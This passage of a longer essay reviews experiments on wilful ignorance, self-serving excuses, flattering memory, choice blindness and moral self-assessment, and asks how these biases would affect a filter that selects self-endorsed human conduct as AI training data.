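Many of these experiments are versions of the dictator game, which Konow also used. One player, the dictator, decides how to split money with an anonymous stranger, who has no say and can't retaliate. Someone who cared only about money would keep everything, but most people give something. The usual explanation is that they care how the other person fares.

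Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested this explanation in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. (Jason Dana is unrelated to the Dana who divides the bonus.) Their dictators chose between option A, which paid them six dollars, and option B, which paid them five. In the plain version, the recipient got one dollar under A and five under B, so a dictator could give up one dollar to get her four more. Only 26 per cent chose A.

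In the second version, dictators knew their own payments but not the recipient's. Her payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case A was better for both. Dictators could click a button to find out for free, but 44 per cent didn't. When the two people's interests conflicted, 63 per cent of dictators now chose A.

Larson and Capra (2009) reprint the full results in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. The increase came from the dictators who hadn't looked, all of whom chose A when interests conflicted. Among those who had looked, 25 per cent did, about the same as in the plain version. These percentages come from very few people, with 19 dictators in the plain version and 32 in the other. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

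### How often people choose not to know

Larson and Capra suspected that the button might have produced the result. Clicking it takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge harm through inaction more leniently than harm through action. They replaced the button with two folders, one revealing the recipient's payments and one hiding them, so that every dictator had to open one. They paid participants in envelopes so that even the experimenters did not know who had chosen what. The experiment involved 54 students, half of them recipients. Selfish choices rose from 22 per cent in the plain version to 78 per cent when dictators could stay ignorant, and 53 per cent opened the folder that hid the payments.

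Later studies confirm the pattern but suggest a smaller effect. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. When people could choose whether to learn how their decision affected someone else, 40 per cent on average avoided finding out, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people were given the information. In the original experiment the difference was 37 points.

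*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) collected the results of 14 studies that used the original game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45 per cent) stayed ignorant, though the rate ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. In one experiment, the rate dropped sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and almost to zero when they would see the payments unless they declined. Time pressure made ignorance more common. Asking people what they thought others would do made it much rarer, for reasons that remain unclear. Grossman and Hua also cite studies in Norway and studies of charitable donations that found no effect.

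Small costs also affect how many people choose not to know. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment with an envelope that was either empty or held a ten-dollar donation to charity. Participants could open it before deciding whether to donate its contents or take about 2.50 dollars for themselves. Slightly under half left it closed when opening it was free. About 70 per cent did so when opening it cost ten cents, and about 30 per cent when leaving it closed cost ten cents. A developer who collected examples from two similar offices could therefore find many excused wrongs in one and few in the other, only because the second office sent its time sheets to everybody.

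Some people avoid the decision altogether. In another experiment that Bénabou and Henkel review, about 28 per cent of dictators took nine dollars and a guarantee that the recipient would never hear of the game, instead of playing it with ten dollars to divide. The recipient got nothing, but a record of the dictators' conduct would show only that they had accepted nine dollars, which they seem to have little reason to disown.

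### Excuses or inattention

Someone who doesn't click a button may not have understood what it was for. Bénabou and Henkel cite a study in which 22 per cent of participants misunderstood important aspects of even an ordinary dictator game. Grossman and Hua accept that inattention, limited working memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable part of the ignorance.

In 2023, Exley and Kessler separated excuse-seeking from confusion and inattention by adding a control condition to the hidden-payoff game. The dictator made the same choice, with the same button, but a third participant received the five or six dollars. Since the dictator had nothing to gain from A, she needed no excuse for choosing it, but a confused or inattentive dictator would still ignore the button. Across several experiments, 62 to 73 per cent of dictators avoided the information in the original version. Significantly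 fewer did so in the control condition, but the rate stayed high. Exley and Kessler attribute only about 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance to concern for self-image.

If that proportion held for the 40 per cent in the meta-analysis, only about 8 to 14 people in 100 would be staying ignorant to have an excuse. This may be an underestimate, because people with no money at stake might pay less attention to the whole task. Other experiments also suggest that the avoidance is partly self-serving. Bénabou and Henkel report three experiments in which people could avoid learning their own payment, or both payments, and far fewer did so than avoided learning the recipient's. General inattention should have affected all the payments alike.

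If some dictators overlooked the button, the claim that people do wrong because they have an excuse is weaker. But that wouldn't make an endorsement filter much more reliable. A dictator who overlooked the button also learned nothing unpleasant that would make her regret her choice, and she may approve of it as readily as one who avoided the button on purpose.

### Risk as a reason not to give

People can also find an excuse in facts they already know. For example, someone who would rather keep her money can say she didn't donate because the donation might achieve nothing. Exley (2016) separated this excuse from a real dislike of risk by asking people to choose between a certain sum and a lottery that might pay nothing. She varied who would receive each, as Bénabou and Henkel explain in their review.

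| Certain sum goes to | Lottery prize goes to | Participants' attitude to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | Ordinary dislike of risk |
| Charity | Charity | About the same dislike |
| Participant | Charity | Stronger dislike |
| Charity | Participant | Weaker dislike |

The first two rows are the control, and they show that people dislike risk about equally for themselves and for a charity when they can't gain at the charity's expense. If risk aversion alone explained their choices, the other two rows would look the same. Instead, people treated risk as a good reason not to give when the charity would bear it, but gave it little weight when they would bear it themselves.

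A person who values her own money more than the charity's would also favour herself in the last two rows. Exley therefore first measured how much money for the charity each participant considered as good as a given sum for herself, and set the amounts accordingly. She also found that the pattern was stronger among people who avoided information in the hidden-payoff game, which suggests that some people look for excuses and use whichever is available.

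Bénabou and Henkel cite a later experiment that found an effect of similar size when the odds were unknown. In another experiment they describe, people added simple sums to compare payments. They made very few mistakes when a mistake could only benefit one charity over another, but a significant number when it put money in their own pockets. A person who has miscounted in her own favour can sincerely call it a slip, as the customer at the newsstand could have if she had not noticed the wrong bill at once.

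Later studies have not confirmed every proposed excuse. A 2015 experiment found that people who had more to gain from treating another player selfishly were more likely to believe that player had been selfish towards them. Bénabou and Henkel report that follow-up studies generally did not find this effect.

### Advisers who learn of their commission first

In these experiments, people need an excuse for something they want to do. Gneezy and colleagues (2020) studied whether an incentive can change what people believe is good advice. As Bénabou and Henkel describe it, participants acted as financial advisers and recommended one of two investments to a client. One investment paid the adviser a commission but had lower returns for the client. Some advisers learned of the commission before evaluating the investments, and others only afterwards.

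All the advisers had the same reason to recommend the investment that paid them a commission, but those who knew about the commission from the start were significantly more likely to recommend it. When they found out mattered only if the investments differed in risk in a way that left room for argument, as Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning would predict. In those cases, advisers who had known from the start were also more likely to choose the same investment for themselves. They would have had little reason to choose it if they knew their advice was bad, so at least some of them had probably convinced themselves it was good.

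The design builds on the 1995 lawsuit experiment, in which people learned their role before or after reading the file. A 2019 replication of that experiment found a much smaller effect, which is a reason for caution, although advice and bargaining are different tasks. In a later study by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), advisers could choose whether to see their incentive or the product's quality first. About half chose to see their incentive first, and they gave more self-serving recommendations. These advisers may have been greedier to begin with, but the result shows that being able to choose the order doesn't lead everyone to protect themselves from bias.

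Generous people may be especially prone to this kind of self-persuasion. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment in which investors shared their gains and losses with others. Protecting investors from part of the losses didn't make them more optimistic about a risky project on average, but it did for those who had earlier given money in a dictator game, as Aronson's version of dissonance theory would predict.

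### A moral reminder that did not replicate

One well-known experiment seemed to show that people cheat less when something reminds them of their moral standards. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published it in 2008 in support of self-concept maintenance theory, which holds that people cheat for gain only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest. They gave 229 people puzzles that involved finding pairs of numbers that add up to ten. Two participants, drawn at random, would receive ten dollars for each puzzle they reported solving. Half of the participants could cheat, because they kept their worksheets and reported only how many puzzles they had solved. Before the puzzles, everyone tried to recall either ten books they had read at school or the Ten Commandments.

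People who couldn't cheat solved about three puzzles. Those who could cheat reported solving 4.22 on average after recalling books, but only 2.77 after recalling the Ten Commandments, so the reminder appeared to eliminate cheating. If that were right, a developer could get cleaner data by reminding people of their principles before they act.

*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 people, using a procedure agreed with the original researchers. In the main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, participants who could cheat reported solving an average of 0.11 more puzzles after recalling the Commandments. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out a reduction close to the original 1.45. No laboratory found a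 reduction that differed clearly from zero, and the results did not depend on how religious the participants were.

The replication removes this support for the theory but doesn't refute it, because it is unclear how much cheating there was for the reminder to prevent. Among people who recalled books, those who could cheat reported solving an average of only 0.15 more puzzles than those who couldn't, a difference that may be due to chance. The gap was 0.56 when Verschuere and colleagues compared the reports of those who could cheat with the answers that could be verified. But some people may have solved puzzles without circling the numbers, which would produce a gap even if everyone was honest.

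Mazar, Amir and Ariely's paper had more than 1,600 citations by the time of the replication, and another article had used the experiment to support policy recommendations to President Obama. Yet nobody had published a direct replication in the ten years since the paper appeared. A single result about excuses or reminders is therefore weak evidence, however famous it is. The hidden-payoff game provides stronger evidence because many groups have repeated it, though they also found that the effect is smaller than it first seemed and has several causes.

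### What a filter would do with excused acts

These experiments support the claim that excuses make selfish acts more common, but people also do wrong without an excuse. In the plain version of the hidden-payoff game, about a quarter of dictators took the extra dollar knowing what it cost the recipient. Bénabou and Henkel also describe an experiment where people rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. An estimated 22 per cent lied to get the highest payment, while up to 39 per cent were honest. Raw data on human conduct will therefore contain some crude vices for a filter to remove.

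The claim that filtering selects for rationalizable vices also requires evidence that people endorse excused acts more often than unexcused ones. Combining the original hidden-payoff results with invented endorsement rates illustrates how much this difference matters. Of every hundred dictators whose interests conflict with the recipient's, 26 choose selfishly in the plain version. In the hidden-payoff version, about 50 choose selfishly without looking at the recipient's payoff and 13 after looking. Suppose people endorse 95 per cent of generous choices, 40 per cent of selfish choices made knowingly, and 80 per cent of selfish choices made in ignorance. Keeping only endorsed choices then halves the selfish share in the plain version, from 26 to 13 per cent, but reduces it only from 63 to 56 per cent in the hidden-payoff version. If people endorsed only 40 per cent of the selfish choices made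 in ignorance, the latter share would fall to 42 per cent.

The experiments measure how often people choose selfishly, but few also measure whether people later endorse the choice. One that comes close let dictators delegate the decision to someone else. According to Bénabou and Henkel, the dictators picked intermediaries with a record of favouring dictators, recipients got less money, and the dictators said they felt less responsible for the outcome. Feeling less responsible for an act probably makes it easier to approve of, but it isn't the same as approval.

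A person who stayed ignorant also doesn't know what she is being asked to endorse. As far as she knows, she took six dollars and may have done the recipient a favour. A developer could tell her that the recipient got one dollar and ask whether she still approves. She might regret the choice, or she might say that she couldn't have known, which would be false because she could have found out by clicking a button.

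Outside raters might also accept that answer. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment in which ignorance could still protect people from others' blame. A registered study, *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, will compare how acceptable people find choices made when the other party's payment is hidden and when it is known. But AI models will make those choices, so no rater will be judging their own act.

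## Experiments on what people remember and the reasons they give afterwards

When a developer asks a woman whether she approves of something she did last month, she can only judge the act as she remembers it. If she remembers being more generous than she was, she may honestly apply a sound standard and still approve of an act that falls short of it. The experiments on fairness ratings couldn't reveal this mistake, because participants rated a single choice they had just made. To find it, researchers need to compare what people later say they did with an exact record of what they did.

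### Remembering a more generous split

*Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with 3,190 people. Each participant made five decisions in a dictator game, each with a different anonymous partner, about what percentage of an unknown sum to give away. The sum was 10 to 30 Swiss francs in the laboratory and 10 to 30 cents online. Participants then took a short test of number skills, after which the researchers unexpectedly asked them what percentage they had given on average and paid a bonus for accurate answers.

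In the first experiment, people remembered giving more than they had. Only the stingier half showed this bias, but the difference between the halves was not statistically significant. Carlson and colleagues suspected that the bias depended on whether people had broken their own standard, so in the next experiments they asked participants, before the decisions, for the least generous split they would find acceptable. The table compares people who gave less than that on average with people who gave at least that much. The effect size *d* expresses the bias in standard deviations, and a positive value means that people remembered giving more than they had.

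| Experiment | Broke their own standard | Kept to their own standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (laboratory) | 69 people, *d* = 0.54 | 165 people, *d* = 0.02 |
| 3 (online) | 143 people, *d* = 0.30 | 461 people, *d* = 0.04 |
| 4a (online) | 231 people, *d* = 0.40 | 478 people, *d* = 0.02 |

The memory bias affected people who had fallen short of their own standards. They are the ones most likely to disown an act if they remember it correctly, so misremembering weakens an endorsement filter where it should work best. People who gave little but thought it was enough showed no significant bias, and they would presumably approve of what they did even if they remembered it better.

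The bias was far from universal, though. In the third experiment, 79 of the 143 people who broke their standard recalled their average exactly. About two thirds of the other 64, or roughly 30 per cent of all those who broke their standard, remembered being more generous than they were. Some of them may still have remembered falling short.

People also tended to be less confident when their memories were further off, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.64. A developer could ask contributors how well they remember an act and set aside approvals from those who are unsure, but this would still miss people who are confident in a wrong memory.

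### Guessing, lying and room for error

Carlson and colleagues tested a version of the idea that these flattering memories are innocent guesses from what people usually do or think right. If people were guessing from their own standard, those who had given more than it required should have remembered giving less than they did. They showed no such bias, and their errors went in each direction about equally often.

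Some participants might have known the truth and given up part of the bonus to claim they had been generous. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the decisions were anonymous and participants knew the research team could check their answers. Scores on a questionnaire that measures the habit of giving self-flattering answers also had little or no relation to what people said they remembered.

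Another possible explanation is that stingy people have more room to err upwards. Someone who gave 5 per cent can overestimate by a lot but underestimate by only five points, so careless answers alone would look self-serving. But people with low standards remembered accurately, which counts against this explanation. The last two experiments tested it better, because they kept the amounts the same and changed who was responsible for them.

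### The same splits without a choice

In experiment 4a, 709 people divided the money freely. In experiment 4b, Carlson and colleagues matched each of 579 new participants with someone from experiment 4a and made them transfer the same five amounts in the same order as that person. The new participants first stated their own standard, expecting to choose for themselves. They then learned that they would have no say and that the amounts were random. For each transfer, they moved a slider to the percentage shown on the screen. On a seven-point scale, they rated their responsibility for the amounts at 2.1 on average, compared with 6.3 among the people who chose freely.

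Among the matched pairs, people who had freely broken their own standard overestimated their giving (*d* = 0.42). Those who had to copy the same splits overestimated much less (*d* = 0.11), and that smaller overestimate could be due to chance. Both groups had the same numbers to remember and the same room for error, so the numbers alone can't explain the bias.

In the forced group, 217 people had to give less than they personally thought fair, and they still remembered giving more than they had (*d* = 0.28). Carlson and colleagues suggest that some of them felt responsible despite having no choice, perhaps because they had moved the slider. The bias was close to zero among the 138 who said they felt no responsibility (*d* = 0.05) and larger among the 79 who felt some (*d* = 0.50).

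This pattern fits Aronson's version of dissonance theory. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to feel responsible, and they acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, people who felt responsible for an amount described as random in the instructions may have read less carefully.

Carlson and colleagues also excluded many participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks or doubting the set-up. They analysed 2,235 of the 3,190 participants, and only 579 of the 1,036 in the forced-choice experiment. They report that the findings hold when they include everyone.

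### Forgetting selfish choices without improving them

In Saucet and Villeval's *Motivated Memory in Dictator Games* (2019), participants played 12 games, each with a selfish option and one that was better for the recipient. After a distracting task, they had to recall the individual amounts the recipient had received, rather than an average. They were right more often about their generous choices than about their selfish ones. This difference disappeared when a computer made the choices, so responsibility seems to matter here too.

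Selfish dictators might have ignored the recipient's amount when they chose, rather than forgotten it later. Saucet and Villeval therefore asked another group of dictators to recall their own amounts. They also remembered these less well after selfish choices, although they presumably cared most about their own amounts.

Saucet and Villeval found no clear evidence that the errors themselves were self-serving. After selfish choices, people were more inclined to overestimate what the recipient got, but the same was true when the computer had chosen. The errors were also about as large after selfish choices as after generous ones.

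The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a remembered average can be too high even if no single memory is. Suppose a man gives 50, 40, 10, 0 and 0 per cent, an average of 20. Forgetting one of the zeros raises the average he remembers to 25, and forgetting both raises it to 33. Carlson and colleagues suggest that participants in their experiments may have made a similar error because selfish choices came to mind less easily than generous ones.

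Selective forgetting matters most for an endorsement filter if contributors supply examples of their conduct from memory, because generous acts will then be overrepresented before anyone approves or disapproves of them. Paying for accuracy may not help much. When Saucet and Villeval offered money for correct answers, people recalled more of their generous choices correctly, but not more of their selfish ones. Saucet and Villeval infer that people hadn't forgotten the selfish choices and just put less effort into retrieving them. If that is right, a reminder should help people recall many of them.

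### The claim of unethical amnesia

In *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, Kouchaki and Gino (2016) argued from nine studies with more than 2,100 people that people suffer from "unethical amnesia", in which memories of their own wrongs become less clear and vivid. The Conversation's *We behave a lot more badly than we remember* describes one of the studies, in which 70 people could earn more by misreporting dice throws. A few days later, those who had cheated remembered the game less clearly and in less detail than those who hadn't.

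A vague memory can still be accurate. To use an example from Carlson and colleagues, someone may only vaguely recall the moment she tipped a barista yesterday but still know how much she gave. Only one of the nine studies tested whether people's memories were accurate, and its participants had read a story about cheating in an exam and imagined themselves in it.

FORRT's replication atlas records two failed attempts to replicate the work. The first, in 2018, repeated the accuracy test in three studies with about 230 people each. Participants who had imagined cheating in an exam or driving away after damaging a parked car remembered the details of the story a week later about as accurately as those who had imagined behaving well.

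*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports the second failed replication. In the study, 162 social scientists traded, for money, on which of 41 published experiments would replicate. The experiment from Kouchaki and Gino's paper was among the 12 the traders considered least likely to replicate, and eight of those 12 failed. Its replication had 584 participants, up from 258 in the original, and found no significant effect.

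In 2023, other researchers alleged that someone had tampered with the data in several of Gino's papers, which she denies having done. Many Co-Authors is a website where her collaborators state who collected the data for their joint work. Kouchaki's answers there indicate that Gino was involved in collecting the data for three of the nine studies on unethical amnesia. Kouchaki never had the raw data for those three and doesn't have what she would need to reproduce their results, so she can't verify them. This isn't evidence that the results are wrong. Gino wasn't involved in collecting the data for the other six, including the study that tested accuracy.

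*Dishonest Deed, Clear Conscience*, a related 2011 paper by Shu, Gino and Bazerman, claimed that cheating leads to moral disengagement and motivated forgetting. In a statement on Many Co-Authors dated May 2025, Bazerman writes that he took part in a failed direct replication of one of its four studies and no longer stands by the paper's claims. Kim and colleagues mention motivated forgetting after cheating in their case against imitation. That part of their argument now needs other support. The money-splitting experiments provide some, though they concern stinginess rather than cheating.

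People's reasons for forgetting may also matter. *Unethical amnesia responds more to instrumental than to hedonic motives* (2020) compares forgetting a wrong to feel better with forgetting it because doing so serves some further purpose, and finds that the further purpose has more influence. A developer who pays contributors for every act they approve of would give them such a purpose.

Serious wrongs may be harder to forget. Carlson and colleagues note that emotional events are usually easier to remember, and that people who have physically harmed someone may remember it long afterwards. They studied minor unfairness between strangers, which they expected to cause too little guilt to fix the act in memory. Forgetting is therefore more likely to let small acts of stinginess than acts of violence through a filter for endorsed behaviour.

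### Whether mood explains it

People in a bad mood still recalled positive feedback better than negative feedback in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?* (Prati and Saucet, 2025). The paper tested whether flattering memories could be a side effect of mood, since people in a good or neutral mood recall pleasant things more easily, and most people feel good rather than bad for most of the day. It combined a laboratory experiment, which used a video clip to put people in a bad mood, with a nationally representative survey that included people whose mood was usually low. If mood were the whole explanation, people in a bad mood should have lost the preference for pleasant memories.

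This makes it more plausible that people remember selectively because they want to think well of themselves. But Prati and Saucet's participants recalled feedback they had received, and people may find it easier to forget criticism than how they treated someone else.

### Defending answers one did not give

Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice for another. In 2012 the Swedish researchers Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested whether people would notice a switch in their moral opinions. They gave 160 people a 12-statement questionnaire on a clipboard. Some participants rated general moral principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

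When participants turned the page, a hidden patch of glue on the clipboard pulled away two of the statements and exposed reversed versions underneath, but left the ratings in place. A woman who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that they should be allowed to. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers.

Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of the two. Many then argued coherently for the view they had rejected a few minutes earlier, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original opinion on at least one of the reversed statements.

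Strandberg and colleagues repeated the trick with political opinions in 2018. In the first of two experiments, participants corrected only half of the altered answers. Their opinions also shifted towards the answers they hadn't given, and the shift was still measurable a week later. The shift was considerably larger when the researchers had asked participants for arguments supporting the answer than when they had only asked them to confirm it. The second experiment had the same results.

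Participants gained nothing from the reversed answers, so these experiments don't demonstrate self-serving bias. They fit Bem's self-perception theory better, since participants seem to have inferred their opinions from the answers in front of them. Some may have noticed the change and been too polite to mention it, although politeness doesn't easily explain why their opinions had moved a week later. People may be less sure of their opinion about surveillance than of how they treated a colleague, so the rates of accepting false accounts of real acts could be much lower.

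The results still count against asking contributors to justify each approval in the hope that they will withdraw any they can't give a good reason for. People can give good reasons for opinions they never expressed, so a fluent justification is weak evidence that the approval rests on those reasons. Asking for one could also make contributors more committed to their approval. It would be safer to ask for reasons only after recording the verdict, if at all.

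### What a record can correct

A developer who has logs of people's behaviour can show them what they did before asking whether they approve of it. This should correct most memory errors. The man who remembers giving 33 per cent would see that he gave 20. If he thinks 30 is fair, he may then disapprove of the split.

A record of the split would not change Dana's mind, because she already knows that she kept 650 euros. She remembers Ravi's late evenings badly, so the developer would have to show her the time sheets as well. She might then admit that the split was unfair, or she might decide that her hours were more productive than his, which no log can prove or disprove.

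People's judgement can stay biased even when the facts are in front of them, as it did in the Texas lawsuit experiment and among many of Konow's dictators.

When people judge what they did recently, flattering memory, which a record could correct, seems likely to be a smaller problem than biased judgement. In Carlson and colleagues' third experiment, 24 per cent of people broke their own standard, and about 30 per cent of those remembered being more generous than they were. At most about seven acts in 100 would therefore pass a filter only because of a flattering memory. In the earlier illustration based on Valdesolo and DeSteno's fairness ratings, self-endorsement kept about 50 per cent of the selfish choices and onlookers' ratings kept 18 per cent, although the people who made those choices had no trouble remembering them. This comparison is rough because the acts and the measures differ,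 and memory probably gets worse over months.

A record can also mislead. Many participants in choice-blindness experiments trusted a false written record over their own memory. If a log mistakenly attributed Tom's decision to someone else, that person might accept the decision as their own and even explain why it had been reasonable.

A developer could use this by planting a few false entries among the real ones and counting how many each contributor defends. Someone who readily justifies acts she never did is probably not examining her real acts closely either, so the developer could give her approvals less weight. But the test requires deceiving people, and the 2018 experiments suggest it could also change what they believe, especially if the developer asks them to argue for the false entries. He would at least have to tell them afterwards which entries he had made up.

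## Surveys and field records of self-approval and regret

An endorsement filter can remove only what people disown, so its usefulness depends on how often they do that. The laboratory experiments can't settle this, because the wrongs in them are mostly trivial. Other researchers have asked people about their ordinary days and their crimes, and some have checked people's accounts against records.

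### Wrongs people report during the day

For *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether, in the past hour, they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act.

Participants sent 13,240 reports, of which 1,799 (13.6 per cent) described an immoral act. Many of those acts were other people's. Participants heard about immoral acts more than twice as often as moral ones, but they reported committing fewer immoral acts than moral ones. Even if every immoral act had been the participant's own, the average would be only about 1.4 per person in ten and a half reported hours. The true average must have been lower, so a filter that removed every admitted wrong would leave most everyday conduct in the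 data.

Pacific Standard magazine quotes the psychologist Jesse Graham's view that moral life largely consists of "noting one's own good deeds, and gossiping about the bad deeds of others". Participants decided for themselves what counted as immoral, so although perhaps people really do little wrong in an average hour, they may also have missed some of their own wrongdoing. Dana, for example, would have reported nothing, or possibly a good deed, if her phone had buzzed just after she divided the bonus.

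People who had done something good were more likely than average to report doing something wrong later that day. Pacific Standard takes such unflattering answers as a sign of honesty, which may be right, but honest people can report only the wrongs they recognise. The signals may also have improved their behaviour. *Pragmatic Neuroethics*, a diary study that asked for one report a day, points out that people are reluctant to act unethically when someone is watching.

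Hofmann and colleagues also found that how strongly people regret an act is a poor guide to how bad it was. Religious participants felt more guilt and embarrassment about their immoral acts than non-religious participants, but 249 independent judges who read descriptions of the acts rated the two groups' acts as equally wrong. A filter that removed only strongly regretted acts would therefore keep more of the non-religious participants' immoral acts.

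### Feeling more moral than other people

In surveys, most people rate themselves as more honest and fair than the average person. Some of this difference is reasonable. People know themselves better than they know strangers, so it makes sense to rate the average person cautiously, near the middle of the scale. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2016), Tappin and McKay tried to separate this reasonable part from the rest.

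In one study, participants rated 30 traits, ten of them moral, on seven-point scales for how well each trait described them, how well it described the average person, and how desirable it was. On average, they gave themselves 6.10 for being trustworthy and the average person 4.30. For being manipulative, they gave themselves 2.10 and the average person 3.39.

Tappin and McKay found that each extra point of a moral trait's desirability added 0.76 points to people's ratings of themselves, but only 0.21 to their ratings of the average person. To find out how much of this gap was defensible, they measured how typical each person was by how well their self-ratings predicted the group's average self-rating. The mean slope of this prediction was 0.85 for moral traits, so most people described themselves in much the same way.

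Someone who knew this could use herself as a guide to others, scaling her own ratings down by 0.85 to allow for her uncertainty. Working backwards from the 0.21 that people gave the average person, their own slope should have been

0.21 / 0.85 ≈ 0.25.

It was actually 0.76. Uncertainty about strangers therefore explains only about 0.04 of the gap, and Tappin and McKay call the remaining 0.50 irrational. Of the 270 people in this analysis, 90 per cent showed some irrational inflation on moral traits, compared with 81 per cent on traits such as competence and 50 per cent on sociability.

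The method compares what people think of others with what others think of themselves. It doesn't measure anyone's behaviour, so people may be flattering themselves, or they may describe themselves correctly and be too cynical about everyone else. Tappin and McKay suggest that this cynicism could even be sensible, since trusting a dishonest stranger may do more harm than distrusting an honest one. They also found that the irrational part was unrelated to self-esteem, which is some evidence against the idea that people think themselves morally superior to feel good about themselves.

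In a later paper, *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, Tappin and McKay measured behaviour in two preregistered studies. In the first, one player could send some of 20 cents to another, the researchers tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. The second was a dictator game with 30 cents. People who felt more morally superior were neither more nor less trusting, trustworthy or fair. The researchers had planned for enough people to detect a correlation of 0.15, so they could have missed a weaker one, and larger sums might give a different result. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* describes the wider evidence as inconsistent, citing a study in which people behaved better after criticising someone else.

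So a developer probably can't find well-behaved contributors by asking people how moral they are. But people can think highly of themselves without approving of everything they do. Tom may consider himself more honest than most people and still be ashamed of lying about the bonus.

### Prisoners and their crimes

Another possible explanation for these survey results is that most people really are better than average, because a few very bad people pull the average down. Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Behind bars but above the bar* by surveying people unlikely to be above average. They questioned 85 inmates of a prison in south-east England, most of them convicted of violence or robbery, according to Jarrett (2014) in *Jailed criminals think they are kinder, more trustworthy and honest*.

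The prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on eight of nine traits, including honesty, kindness and morality. They rated themselves average on the ninth, being law-abiding, which is still generous for people convicted of crimes. Their criminal records made a higher rating hard to defend, whereas a prisoner can call himself kind because of how he treats his family.

The prisoners were rating their characters in these answers, and self-endorsement looks less hopeless when prisoners judge their crimes. Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners*, asked 85 men in two British prisons about their crimes, which were mostly sexual offences. The test statistics imply that about 62 per cent admitted guilt and 68 per cent accepted blame. On seven-point scales, they rated their own crime 5.86 for being morally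 wrong and 2.35 for being justified. They judged the same crime about equally wrong when someone else had committed it.

On these figures, a filter that kept only behaviour people endorse in themselves would remove most of the crimes. This supports the idea that people usually disavow crude vices, even when they think highly of themselves.

About 73 per cent of the prisoners denied having intended their crime. The prisoners also considered their crimes less planned and more out of character than the typical prisoner's. But they were less inclined to blame hardship for their own imprisonment than for other prisoners', the opposite of what we would expect from a self-serving bias. At least half believed that most people had committed a violent, sexual or drug-related crime, a belief that could let them condemn their own crime and still consider themselves normal.

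Other wrongdoers may be less frank. A court had already established what these men did, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that repeated urging to reform may have made denial harder. Someone who hasn't been caught doesn't face that pressure. Some of the prisoners who denied their guilt may also have been innocent.

### Blaming an earlier self

The prisoners also rated themselves as better on their worst trait than when they committed the crime, and they expected to improve more over the next five years than men outside prison expected to. A person who believes he has changed can condemn what he did without thinking much worse of himself now.

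The psychologist Matthew Stanley and his colleagues found a similar pattern in the general population in 2017. They asked people to recall times they had lied to someone or hurt someone emotionally, and times others had done the same to them. People judged their own acts less wrong than other people's, but judged their older acts more harshly than their recent ones. They were hardest on acts from periods when they felt they had been very different people.

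Perhaps distance helps people to be fair, because they no longer have to defend the person who did the act. Or they may exaggerate how bad they used to be so that they seem better now. People may also forget minor wrongs within a few years, so the old ones they still recall are mostly serious. Only the first explanation would make later judgements more trustworthy.

A developer could ask contributors to review their conduct again after a year or two, and might find that they disown more of it. The developer would have to show them a record of what they did, because people in the laboratory studies misremembered their conduct in flattering ways. The delay would also make the least difference for acts that people still identify with. If Dana still divides bonuses in the same way, she would have little reason to see her 650 euros as the choice of a former self.

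### The same kind of quarrel from two sides

In 1990 Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Sara Wotman asked 63 people to write two true stories, one about making someone angry and one about someone making them angry. Because each person wrote as both perpetrator and victim, the differences between the two sets of stories can't be due to perpetrators being a different kind of person from victims.

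As perpetrators, people tended to describe a single incident that had an understandable cause and was now over, and to think the victim had overreacted. As victims, they more often described a series of provocations, and they saw the other person's behaviour as senseless or unjustified and its effects as lasting.

Suppose a man jokes about a colleague's accent. He remembers it as one remark on a bad day, but for her it was the latest of many. If a developer asks whether he endorses what he did, he will judge that single remark, and the earlier ones may never enter the data. Even if he disowns the joke, he might still leave out most of the harm.

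But the stories were about different events, and people may have chosen milder ones when they were the offender. To address this, Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) had people read the same story and retell it from either the victim's or the perpetrator's side. Both groups distorted it. Victims' accounts are therefore a useful check on perpetrators' accounts, but a developer who replaced self-endorsement with the victim's verdict would introduce the victim's bias.

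### Comparable schools in Pennsylvania

People with professional experience and money at stake show a similar bias. In Pennsylvania, school boards and teachers' unions often cite salaries in comparable districts when they argue about pay. In 1996 Linda Babcock, Xianghong Wang and George Loewenstein published a survey that asked union and school-board presidents across the state to list the districts they considered comparable to their own.

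Unions and boards named about the same number of districts, but the average salary was $27,633 in the districts that unions named and $26,922 in those that boards named. This gap of about 2.5 per cent matters when the two sides are arguing over a yearly rise of a few per cent. Strikes were also more likely where the two sides' lists differed more.

Here both sides agree that teachers should earn about as much as teachers in similar places. As in the injury-lawsuit experiment, the bias is visible only when someone compares the two sides.

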